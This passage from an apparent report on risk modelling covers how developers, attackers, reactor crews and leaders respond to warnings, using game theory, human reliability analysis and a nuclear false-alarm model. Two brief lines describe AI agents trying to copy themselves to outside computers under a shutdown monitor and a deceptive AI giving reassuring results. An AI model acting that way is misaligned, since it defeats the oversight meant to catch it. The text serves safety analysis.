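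Suppose two developers use the same technique, so either both their systems are misaligned or neither is. One outside test covers both systems, and both developers hear any alarm. Each then chooses whether to deploy or hold, without knowing what the other will do. A developer that holds loses 1 if its rival also holds, but 4 if the rival deploys and takes its customers. Each loses 10 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the systems are misaligned, the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 if neither developer deploys, 0.5 if one does and 0.6 if both do.

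After an alarm, the probability of misalignment is 0.6, as before. The expected costs to one developer are

both hold: 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.3

it deploys and its rival holds: 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.0

it holds and its rival deploys: 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.0

both deploy: 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6

If the rival holds, the developer should hold too, because its expected loss is 1.3 rather than 3.0, and if the rival deploys, the developer should deploy, because its expected loss is 3.6 rather than 7.0. So there are two stable outcomes, and both developers prefer the one in which they hold. After silence, the probability of misalignment is only 0.1 and deploying has the lower expected loss whatever the rival does, so the only stable outcome is that both deploy.

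If both hold after alarms and deploy after silence, the total risk is

0.2 × (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.054

or 5.4%. If both always deploy, it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. The table adds the alarm with a detection rate of 0.9.

| Outcome | Risk with the original alarm | Risk with the better alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold after an alarm | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Both always deploy | 12% | 12% |

The better alarm either cuts the risk by more than half or does nothing, and the developers' potential losses are the same in both cases. Even a perfect alarm might not help, because if both developers were certain their systems were misaligned, each would lose 6 by deploying alongside its rival and 9 by holding back while the rival deployed.

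The costs don't determine which outcome will happen, so the modeller has to add an assumption. One reasonable assumption is that the developers reach the outcome they both prefer, perhaps because they can talk to each other or have held back systems before. Another, also reasonable, is that a developer who knows nothing about its rival treats its rival's two choices as equally likely. Holding then has an expected cost of 4.15 and deploying 3.3, so both deploy. The second assumption gives more than twice the risk of the first.

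The developers' choices depend on how much they trust each other. Holding is better for a developer if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold. In a third equilibrium, each holds with a probability of exactly two-thirds after an alarm, but this is fragile because a developer with slightly more confidence in its rival would always hold. The better alarm lowers the threshold to about 61%, so it could still lead both developers to hold if each puts the other's probability of holding between 61% and two-thirds.

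A regulator could also remove the bad outcome by changing the costs. With a penalty above 3.4 for deploying after an alarm, holding would cost a developer less than deploying, even if its rival deploys. Reducing the cost of holding alone from 4 to less than 0.6, for instance by compensating the developer who waits, would have the same effect. A response table could record the effect of a penalty only if someone had already estimated it.

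### Intervening on one developer

The audit example showed that an arrow can give good predictions without representing a cause. Multi-agent influence diagrams have the same weakness, since arrows between their chance nodes need not be causal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced two stricter versions. A causal game requires causal arrows, so an analyst can use it to calculate the effect of an intervention. A structural causal game also specifies exactly how each variable follows from its causes and from chance, so an analyst can use it to work out what would have happened if, say, a company had held back a system that it in fact deployed.

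Hammond and colleagues also draw a node for each actor's policy and for each probability table, with arrows showing what each actor takes into account when choosing a policy. This lets analysts distinguish interventions made before the actors settle their policies from those made afterward.

In the two-developer example the timing makes a big difference. Suppose both developers always deploy, and a new law makes the first one hold after an alarm. If the second has already fixed its policy and can't revise it, the risk is

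0.2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.108

or 10.8%, barely better than 12%. But if the second developer knows about the law in time, it can count on its rival to hold. Holding now costs it 1.3 and deploying costs 3.0, so it holds too, and the risk falls to 5.4%. More than four-fifths of the benefit comes from the company that the law doesn't cover. An analyst who wrote the second developer's response as a fixed table would miss that part and might advise against the law.

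Reactions can also increase the risk, as when the better alarm led the lone developer with L at 30 to deploy silent systems. If that developer had already fixed its policy, the risk would have stayed at 1% instead of rising to 1.9%.

A game can have several equilibria, so Hammond and colleagues propose asking whether a claim is true in all of them. In the two-developer example, the claim that better detection lowers the risk fails this test, because the risk stays at 12% when both always deploy. The claim that the law keeps the risk to 5.4% passes, provided that the second developer can adapt. A claim that passes does not depend on which equilibrium the developers reach, so the test is useful for any model with more than one.

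Research on AI safety has mostly used these diagrams to model the choices of AI systems. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents diagrams of the main proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence. In nearly all of them, every decision node belongs to an AI system. For example, in one proposal two systems debate a question and a person picks the winner, and the person's verdict is a chance node. The feedback from which a system learns what people want is also a chance node. The exception is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person who knows the goal and an AI system that doesn't both act to achieve it. The person has decision nodes too, but shares the AI system's utility nodes.

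Everitt and colleagues studied the incentives each proposal would give an AI system, and a simple model of the human is enough for that. But none of their diagrams includes a company that might deploy an unsafe system because its competitor is about to. Adding one requires deciding whether to treat the company as a single agent that pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues treat AI systems this way when doing so predicts their behavior well, and the same test seems right for companies.

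### Deriving a probability from someone else's decision problem

Hammond and colleagues assume that all the actors know the probabilities and utilities in the game, but real developers don't know how much their rivals fear a catastrophe or would lose by waiting. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, drops this assumption. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), they proposed it because game theory assumes too much common knowledge, and conventional risk analysis, which is done from one party's point of view, can't represent an opponent who thinks strategically.

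The analyst works for one party and treats the other party's choice as a chance node. The probabilities for that node come from a second model, which represents the other party's decision. The analyst is unsure of the other party's goals and beliefs, so the model describes them with probability distributions. The analyst repeatedly draws a set of goals and beliefs from these distributions and finds the best choice for someone who has them. The share of draws in which an option is best becomes the probability that the other party chooses it.

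Suppose a regulator predicting the lone developer's choice thinks L is equally likely to be 2, 10, 15 or 30. With the original alarm, a developer with L at 2 always deploys, one with L at 10 or 15 holds only after an alarm, and one with L at 30 always holds. The regulator should therefore expect the developer to hold with probability 0.75 after an alarm and 0.25 after silence, which gives a risk of about 5.1%.

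The regulator derived those two probabilities from guesses about how much companies fear a catastrophe, rather than taking them from an expert, so they update automatically when the alarm improves. The developer with L at 30 begins to deploy systems that don't set off the alarm, the probability of holding after silence drops to zero, and the risk falls to 3.9%. An analyst who left the probabilities at 0.75 and 0.25 would calculate 3.7%.

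The method is harder to apply when each party is trying to predict the other. In the two-developer example, the first developer needs to estimate the probability that the second will hold after an alarm. The second will hold if it is more than two-thirds confident that the first will hold. If the first has no idea how confident the second is, and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the second holds is one-third. This is below two-thirds, so the first should deploy. If the first instead thinks the second's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 100%, the probability is 83% and the first should hold.

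An analyst using adversarial risk analysis does arrive at an outcome, but only by guessing what one developer thinks of another. The analyst could model that opinion too, by asking what the second developer thinks the first thinks, but would still have to guess at some point.

Adversarial risk analysis needs fewer probability distributions than a full game. When all n parties choose at the same time, *Insider threat modeling* counts n − 1 distributions, one for each party other than the analyst's own. A game in which every party is uncertain about every other needs n × (n − 1). With ten developers, that is 9 instead of 90. Each of the nine can still take a lot of work. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) warns that the analyst must represent the opponent's whole decision process, which typically grows exponentially, as the analyst's own does.

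### Decision makers who make mistakes

Every prediction so far assumes that the actors reliably choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Hammond and colleagues allow for other assumptions, such as actors who settle for any policy that comes close enough to the best. Economists often use another, called quantal response, in which an actor can make any mistake but makes expensive mistakes less often. In its most common form, the probability of holding is

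P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp[λ × (cost of holding − cost of deploying)])

where λ is the actor's sensitivity to costs. At zero, the actor ignores the costs and picks at random. As λ grows, the actor's behavior approaches the best policy.

For the lone developer with L at 10, the loss after an alarm is 1.3 from holding and 3.0 from deploying. With a sensitivity of 1, the developer holds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.7), or about 0.85. Without an alarm, the losses are 1.05 and 0.5, and the developer holds with probability 0.37. The total risk is 4.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities, with results for the original alarm in the middle columns.

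| Sensitivity | Holds after an alarm | Holds after silence | Risk | Risk with the better alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 85% | 37% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 97% | 25% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 6% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 4.6% | 1.9% |

Quantal response connects the fixed-probability model in the first row to the solved influence diagram in the last. With the original alarm, the risk falls and then rises again. A moderately careless developer still holds most of the systems that set off the alarm and, by mistake, some that don't, a few of which are misaligned.

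Quantal response also predicts how the developer will react to the better alarm. With a sensitivity of 1, the probability of holding a silent system drops from 0.37 to 0.29. With the response table, the analyst had to supply this adjustment.

Mistakes do far more damage when there are two developers. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 1, and the first starts out certain that the second will hold after an alarm. The first then holds with probability 0.85, and a rival who knows this holds with probability only 0.71. If each keeps adjusting to the other, the probability falls to 0.56, then 0.37, then 0.18, and settles at about 0.04, where the total risk is nearly 12%. Neither developer wants this outcome, but each is too unreliable for the other to risk holding alone. If both have a sensitivity of 2, they can sustain an outcome in which both usually hold, with a risk of about 6%, though they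 could also end up in one where both rarely do.

At a sensitivity of 1, then, quantal response determines which outcome to expect, but the result depends on the sensitivity, which is hard to estimate. Its value also depends on the unit used to measure payoffs, so a sensitivity that fits choices about money in an experiment can't simply be used in a model of a company's board. It would have to be estimated from choices more like the ones in the model, such as past release decisions or decisions in wargames.

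### The dispute over bioterrorism

Terrorism analysts have already argued about whether to assign probabilities to another party's choices or derive those choices from that party's aims. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. It used an event tree that ran from a group's decision to attack to the consequences. Experts supplied probabilities for the group's choices, such as its target and pathogen, so the assessment treated these choices like any other uncertain events.

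The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the National Research Council to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized mathematical mistakes, models too detailed for the data, and the way the assessment represented terrorists. DHS (2008) had seen a draft of the review that January and quoted it in a long rebuttal. According to the draft, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

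Five members of the review committee, including its chair, Gregory Parnell, then published a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They object that the experts judged terrorists' choices as they would judge an earthquake or a reactor failure. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist group may look for the weakest defense.

Suppose experts think an attacker would use pathogen A with probability 0.7 and pathogen B with probability 0.3. An attack with A would kill 1,000 people and an attack with B would kill 600, so the expected death toll is 880. The government can afford either a vaccine for A, which would cut deaths from A to 100, or better hospitals, which would halve the deaths from each pathogen.

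| Measure | Deaths per attack, fixed probabilities | Deaths per attack, attacker picks the deadlier option |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 880 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine for A | 250 | 600 |
| Better hospitals | 440 | 500 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine is clearly better. But an attacker who can see the vaccine will switch to B, and then the hospitals are better. The analyst gets the final column by solving a decision tree from the end backward. For each defense, the attacker picks the pathogen that kills the most people, and the government picks its defense knowing this.

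Parnell and colleagues recommend three models of this kind. The first, which they call a bioterrorism decision model, treats the actions of terrorists and the United States as decisions and everything else, such as whether an attacker obtains a pathogen, as uncertain. In the second, the government invests in defenses that attackers can see, an attacker responds, and the government then reacts with the defenses it has bought. The third is a game in which the consequences vary at random.

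They also use a less convincing analogy with the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing those towers and using planes, so the calculated risk would have looked insignificant, whereas Al-Qaeda itself didn't assign probabilities to its choices. But the probabilities in an event tree describe the analyst's uncertainty, not the attacker's, and the total risk from all plots can be high even when any one plot is very unlikely in advance. The stronger objection is that fixed probabilities don't change when the defenses do.

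In the first of its two main replies, DHS said its experts had already taken terrorists' aims into account. It cited a February 2007 meeting at which one of the committee's own members, Stephen Pollock, defended the idea that an intelligence analyst could combine an adversary's objectives and cunning into a single probability. This answer is fair as long as the defenses stay the same. But an expert who gives pathogen A a 70% chance today would need a new number for a world with the vaccine, and another for every other defense on the list.

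The second reply was that the proposed models assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most harm. DHS pointed out that even after a decade of work on such predictions, the US government couldn't always make them accurately. A model needs data on the harm attackers expect, and nobody had any. In the invented example, attackers who hadn't heard of the vaccine, or didn't believe it worked, might stay with A and kill 100 people. The 600 in the table is a worst case and could be a poor forecast.

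Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) answered the committee members in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, and Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) gave a longer defense in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argue that expected losses are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that every probability, whether about a terrorist or a machine, depends on what the analyst knows. They accept that terrorists may adapt to defenses and discuss game theory as a further tool.

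The fact that all probabilities depend on someone's knowledge doesn't fully answer the objection. Unlike a machine, an attacker may act on private information, such as a gap in security or a recruit with unusual skills that the defender's experts don't know about. Those experts could be perfectly calibrated on the evidence they have and still be wrong about which defense would send the attacker elsewhere.

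Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Steven Bennett, the second author of the 2010 paper, had managed the DHS assessment, and Parnell had been presenting the bioterrorism decision model at conferences. DHS later promised to adopt the review's credible and actionable recommendations in future assessments. Parnell later published a bioterrorism risk management model with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley. GIT Security's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists their paper alongside the one by Ezell and colleagues and a comment called "The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory". *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) cites a 2011 comparison of the two approaches that Parnell wrote with Jason Merrick.

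The committee seems to have been right about comparing defenses, and DHS about the difficulty of forecasting. Adversarial risk analysis derives the attacker's choice from the attacker's aims, as the committee wanted. It also lets the analyst be unsure what the attacker believes, which addresses DHS's main worry about the alternatives. Its drawback is that someone has to supply the probability distributions.

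### Attackers and defenders in models of AI misuse

Recent models of AI-assisted cyberattacks use the same approach DHS took in 2006. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine Bayesian networks for different kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each network combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts, or language models simulating experts, estimate how these quantities change as AI systems solve harder problems on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

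The number of attackers and the number of attempts depend largely on people's choices, but both are modeled as chance nodes whose input is the AI system's benchmark score. An attacker's expected profit and fear of arrest affect these numbers only through the judgment of whoever estimates them.

Each network also covers one fixed combination of attacker, target and method. For example, there are separate networks for ransomware attacks on small and large companies. If AI made large companies much easier to attack, some gangs would presumably switch to them from small ones, lowering the risk in one network and raising it in the other. An expert could allow for this when estimating the number of attackers, as DHS's analysts allowed for terrorists' aims, but no arrow connects the two networks.

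Defenders have even fewer choices. Murray and colleagues make the level of defense depend on the type of target, so a hospital has the defenses typical of a hospital. The networks have no decision node that would let the hospital spend more on security in response to a wave of AI-assisted attacks. An AI developer who held back a dangerous system or gave it better safeguards would not change the results either, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, whether by getting around its safeguards or by modifying an openly released model.

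These simplifications are sensible for the networks' main purpose, which is to estimate how much risk AI adds when attackers make full use of it. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. But they hope the method will help defenders decide which protections to buy first, and for that purpose, treating attackers' behavior as fixed could mislead in the same way as in the example of the vaccine and the hospitals. A protection that blocks one method of attack will look more valuable than it is if attackers can easily switch to another.

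Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the ransomware networks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability that each step of an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could be because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Another possible reason is that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how many people will decide to become criminals. A modeller who gave the attackers a utility node would need different estimates, such as the typical ransom, the cost of an attempt and the chance of arrest. Experts might find these easier to provide, since insurers and police forces have at least some records.

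## What goes inside the node: time pressure, incentives and organisation

A chief executive who would hold back a dangerous system can't do so if nobody tells her about the warning signs. Predicting her choice from her aims assumes that the evidence reaches her, that she understands it and still has time to act. MTAIR has an input for time (how fast AI is progressing) but none for how evidence is passed on within an organization.

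People who analyze the safety of reactors, ships and missile warning systems have worked on this problem for decades. They divide a human response into parts, such as noticing a fault, diagnosing it and acting on it, and estimate how conditions such as time pressure affect each part.

### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task they are trying to do properly. The analyst enters the estimate in an event tree or fault tree, next to the failure rates of pumps and valves.

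One of the oldest methods, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), comes from a handbook the NRC published in 1983. The analyst divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up a basic error rate for each step and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. THERP also accounts for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss a problem 10% of the time. If a colleague has already missed it, and the analyst judges the two reviews highly dependent, THERP raises the reviewer's probability of missing it to (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%.

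SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is much quicker to use. It starts from only two nominal error rates, 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the relevant rate by a number for each of eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and how the organization runs its work. Each multiplier is 1 under normal conditions and higher under worse ones.

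Take a crew that has barely enough time to diagnose a fault (a multiplier of 10), is under high stress (2) and faces a highly complex situation (5). The multipliers come to 100, and 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the crew would be certain to fail. With extreme stress, which has a multiplier of 5, the answer would be 2.5, which can't be a probability. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses an adjustment formula:

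P(error) = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here N is the nominal rate and C is the product of the multipliers. For this crew,

P(error) = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50

The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so odds of 1 to 99 for a diagnosis error become 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. Under the same conditions, the probability of an error in carrying out an action is about 9%, so most of the risk of error comes from the diagnosis.

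Oddly, the adjustment makes high stress seem to add almost nothing to the crew's error probability, because stress is the third worse-than-normal factor and so triggers the adjustment. If the crew had little time and a complex problem but normal stress, only two factors would be worse than normal, and SPAR-H would use plain multiplication: 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5.

After these calculations, the NRC's guidance for its own analysts adds steps for dependence between errors and for a minimum error probability. Analysts have to identify the possible error before they start, since SPAR-H only estimates its probability.

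SPAR-H's main documents didn't clearly explain where its multipliers came from, so Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Most of the multipliers trace back to THERP, which means that similar answers from THERP and SPAR-H aren't independent confirmation.

### Testing the predictions on real crews

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first major comparison of such predictions with what crews do. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions covering fifteen possible failures. Their methods included THERP variants, SPAR-H and newer approaches that start from stories of how a crew might go wrong. The analysts didn't know how the crews had performed, and the staff who scored the crews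 didn't know the predictions.

Each accident had an easy and a hard version. In one accident, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the leaking generator. Every crew managed the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that would normally help identify the leak had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews didn't isolate the generator as required.

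Predictions for the same failure varied widely between methods, although every team had the same detailed description of the task. This table gives some of the least accurate predictions, which come from two teams that used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP.

| Possible failure | Predicted probability | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the generator, hard version | 0.02 | 7 of 14 |
| Another of the hardest tube-rupture tasks | 0.025 | All |
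| Reducing pressure, hard version | 0.025 | 2 of 14 |
| Reducing pressure, easy version | 0.004 | 1 of 14 |
| A task after a loss of feedwater | 0.312 | None |

Fourteen crews are too few to measure a small probability, so the last three rows are weak evidence. The first row is much stronger evidence, because if each crew had an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of seven or more failures would be far below one in a million.

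In the tube-rupture accidents, crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as it changed, even while following their emergency procedures. Both teams had assumed that crews would have no more diagnosing to do by that point. In the hard version of the feedwater accident, two of the three water-level readings were wrong. Some crews watched the levels without noticing the problem because they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply.

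The results also depended on who did the analysis. For one feedwater task, one ASEP team included diagnosis and predicted a failure rate of 31%. The other left diagnosis out and treated the hard version as identical to the easy one. This is only one comparison, and the study wasn't designed to test whether analysts using the same method agree. But *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* also reports that results depend on each analyst's knowledge and experience, which it attributes to unclear guidance. It puts the gap between calculated and experimental results at "close to three digits", presumably a factor of nearly a thousand.

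None of the methods was consistently the best, and none consistently overestimated the probability of failure, so a modeller can't treat any of them as a safe upper limit. The methods that started from stories often described correctly how crews would get into trouble, but their probabilities weren't necessarily better. On this evidence, human reliability analysis is better at identifying why crews fail than at predicting how often they will. The NRC concludes that it can predict crew performance but needs important improvements.

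The study also casts doubt on how analysts usually model repeated failures. In the feedwater accident, every crew that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence rules and were too pessimistic, because the crews received new information after missing the deadline. Similarly, a developer that ignores one alarm may well respond to the next, particularly if it is clearer.

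Partly in response, the NRC worked on a new family of methods called IDHEAS. One of them, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a response into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The NRC then paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for how this method accounts for the conditions that affect error rates.

### How management changes the risk

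SPAR-H includes an organization's way of working as one of eight multipliers. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) gives management a much larger role. It argues that classical risk analysis concentrates on the physical system and doesn't account for why people make errors.

Their method, System-Action-Management (SAM), has three levels. The first is an ordinary risk model of the physical system. The second adds the decisions and actions that change the probabilities in it, and the third adds the management factors that change those decisions and actions. If m stands for the management factors and a for a combination of actions, then

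P(failure | m) = Σ P(failure | a) × P(a | m)

where the sum runs over the possible combinations of actions. The formula assumes that management affects the outcome only through what people do.

The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* applies SAM to a ship that loses propulsion, drifts and runs aground. Budgets and deadlines influence maintenance, and poor maintenance makes the loss of propulsion more likely. Personnel policy influences the crew's skill, and an unskilled crew makes the grounding more likely. The example has no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

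Suppose a well-maintained ship loses propulsion on 1% of voyages and a badly maintained one on 3%. After that, a skilled crew runs aground 10% of the time and an unskilled crew 30%. A company with a generous budget maintains 90% of its ships well and has skilled crews on 80% of them. With a tight budget, both figures fall to 50%. Assuming that maintenance and skill vary independently within each company, the risk of running aground per voyage is

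generous budget: (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03) × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0017

tight budget: (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.03) × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.0040

The tight budget more than doubles the risk. If the company could afford to restore only one thing to its earlier level, it should choose maintenance, which would bring the risk down to 0.0024, compared with 0.0028 for crew skill.

The National Academies used SAM to criticize a risk study of oil shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which had assumed that human error causes 80% of the risk and technical failure 20%. An analyst can trace almost any technical failure to someone's decision, and may then count the same mistake twice. The actual share of risk due to human error also varies from system to system. In the invented example, a company with perfect maintenance and crews would still have a risk of 0.001, so human factors account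 for about 40% of the risk with the generous budget and 75% with the tight one.

Paté-Cornell and Murphy describe using SAM to study the Piper Alpha oil platform accident, the management of the space shuttle's heat shield, and the risks to patients under anesthesia. The variety of these settings suggests that SAM's three levels could suit an AI developer too. The action might be an engineer's decision to report a worrying test result, and the management factors might include bonuses for meeting a launch date.

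As in MTAIR, the arrows in the National Academies' diagram do not necessarily show causes. If companies with tight budgets also tend to own older ships, estimates based on records of past groundings will overstate the benefit of spending more on maintenance.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Missile warning is closer to the AI case, because a few leaders must decide what to do about an alarm that may be false. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how the United States or Russia might mistakenly conclude that the other had attacked and launch missiles in response. (Barrett and Baum later built ASI-PATH.) The paper's fault tree follows an alarm through three stages in the US system and assumes the Russian system works in much the same way.

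| Stage | What leads to it in normal times | US record, 1977–1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One type of sensor indicates a possible attack | 43 to 255 a year |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type of sensor supports the first | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three |
| Missile Attack Conference | Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president | None |

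Staff therefore dismissed nearly all of the 999 first-stage alarms in those seven years without escalating them. The US military stopped releasing these counts in the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the rates haven't changed much since then.

In a crisis, the model also lets a first-stage alarm go straight to the leaders if nobody explains it in time. Staff take an average of y minutes to resolve an alarm, and the leaders have w minutes before they must decide. With exponentially distributed resolution times, the probability that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

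P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

The most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. If Russia appears to be under attack from land-based missiles in the United States, its leaders most likely have about 16 minutes, and only about 1% of alarms would still be unresolved. If the missiles appear to come from a submarine near the Russian coast, the leaders have almost no time, and nearly every alarm would be unresolved, even though the staff and sensors are equally good in both cases.

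The model has much less to offer on the launch decision itself. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false warning. In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and Russia's leaders chose not to launch. Starting from complete ignorance, in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, n cases without a launch give an average launch probability of

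1 / (n + 2)

For periods of low tension, n is 1, so the average probability is one-third. Barrett and colleagues found no relevant case for a crisis, so the probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of one-half. Neither figure is based on information about how leaders think. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they left out most of a large literature on nuclear decision making.

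They use the same kind of estimate for the chance that a second-stage alarm reaches the third stage. If none of 30 second-stage alarms has gone further, the average probability that the next one will is 1/32. With only 15 alarms, it would be 1/17. Halving the number of alarms would cut the expected number that reach the third stage by only about 6%, because fewer alarms also provide less evidence that officers handle them well. This calculation is reasonable when the analyst is unsure about the past, but it would be wrong for valuing a new sensor, since installing one doesn't erase the evidence from earlier alarms.

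The June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published article, estimates an average risk of inadvertent nuclear war of about 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis lowers the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The launch probabilities, decision times and number of second-stage alarms are among the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty.

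History does little to narrow this range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting an average estimate above about 8% a year. If the true risk were 2% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of going 37 years without one.

Even so, the model can be useful for choosing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. In the version of the model where only crises are dangerous, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. Every path to war in that version passes through the same launch decision, so changing the launch probability changes the risk with and without the precaution by about the same proportion. A government could therefore reasonably favor moving the submarines without knowing what its leaders would do.

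### Engineers, boards and ministers

These methods suit some AI decisions much better than others. They suit the decisions of an engineer who monitors AI agents overnight, under written instructions to shut down any agent that tries to copy itself to an outside computer. Like a reactor operator, she has a definite task and a limited time, and everyone agrees on what would count as a mistake. An inspector who checks a developer's test reports against a list of legal requirements is in a similar position.

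A board that deploys a system after an alarm may not have made a mistake by its own standards. It may have understood the evidence and decided that the profit was worth the risk. In the running example, a developer with L at 2 always deploys, and better training or clearer displays wouldn't change that. A minister deciding whether to delay a release may likewise have to weigh public safety against jobs or a rival country's progress. Human reliability analysis can't be used to identify the wrong choice until somebody has decided which aim comes first. IDHEAS-ECA includes decision-making, but it too calculates the probability of a failure.

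The multipliers don't transfer either. The nominal rates they adjust describe trained operators in control rooms, and researchers adapting SPAR-H to the petroleum industry have suggested changing its factors, levels and multipliers. Boards also make few decisions of this kind, and researchers can't observe a group of similar boards responding to the same alarm during routine training.

Several of the conditions behind the multipliers do carry over, as questions that a modeller should ask:

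- How much time is there? In a reactor, physics largely sets the deadline. The same may be true when an AI system is already causing damage. A launch date is a deadline that the company set for itself, so in a SAM model it belongs with the management factors.
- How clear is the evidence? The Halden crews struggled when instruments failed, but the instruments weren't trying to mislead them. A deceptive AI system might produce reassuring results precisely when it is most dangerous.
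- Who has the authority to act? A reactor crew can usually operate the controls itself, whereas an engineer at an AI company may need a vice president's approval.
- What does delay cost, and who pays? A leader who waits too long during a real missile attack may lose the ability to respond. A developer that waits a week can still release its system, though perhaps after a competitor.

AI risk modeling has already adopted some of the nuclear tradition. Jackson and colleagues describe PRA for AI, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems. It traces paths from a system's characteristics to harms in society and gives bands of risk instead of single probabilities. It organizes hazards by the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can affect, and the areas of society it could harm. SAM's second and third levels would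 add the people who might interrupt these paths and the organization they work for.

The running example shows why a modeller should keep reliability and motive apart. Let q be the probability that staff interpret an alarm correctly and get it to the chief executive in time, and let w be the probability that she then holds the system back. If the message doesn't get through, she acts as she would after silence and holds with probability 0.4. Then

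P(holds | alarm) = q × w + (1 − q) × 0.4

With q at 0.9 and w at 0.95, the developer holds after about 90% of alarms, as in the original response table. The next table lowers q and w in turn. The value of 0.5 for q is the SPAR-H crew's chance of a correct diagnosis, used only as an illustration. For simplicity, the developer holds 40% of silent systems in every case.

| Situation | q | w | Risk with the original alarm | Risk with the better alarm |
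|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, little pressure to launch | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Too little time | 0.5 | 0.95 | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Strong pressure to launch | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.1% | 6.0% |

With the original alarm, giving staff enough time cuts the risk by 1.2 percentage points if the chief executive is willing to hold, but by only 0.2 points if she is under strong pressure to launch. The better alarm also helps little under that pressure. Human reliability analysis can help estimate q, though the Halden results suggest wide error bars even for well-trained crews. To estimate w, the modeller has to know what the chief executive wants and what she would lose by holding.

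## Where the probabilities of human response come from

A modeller has to estimate w, the chief executive's willingness to hold back a system once the alarm reaches her. No researcher has watched a large sample of chief executives make this decision, so the modeller can instead ask experts what they expect, watch people face the decision in a game, or look up what companies and governments did after earlier warnings.

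### Asking experts

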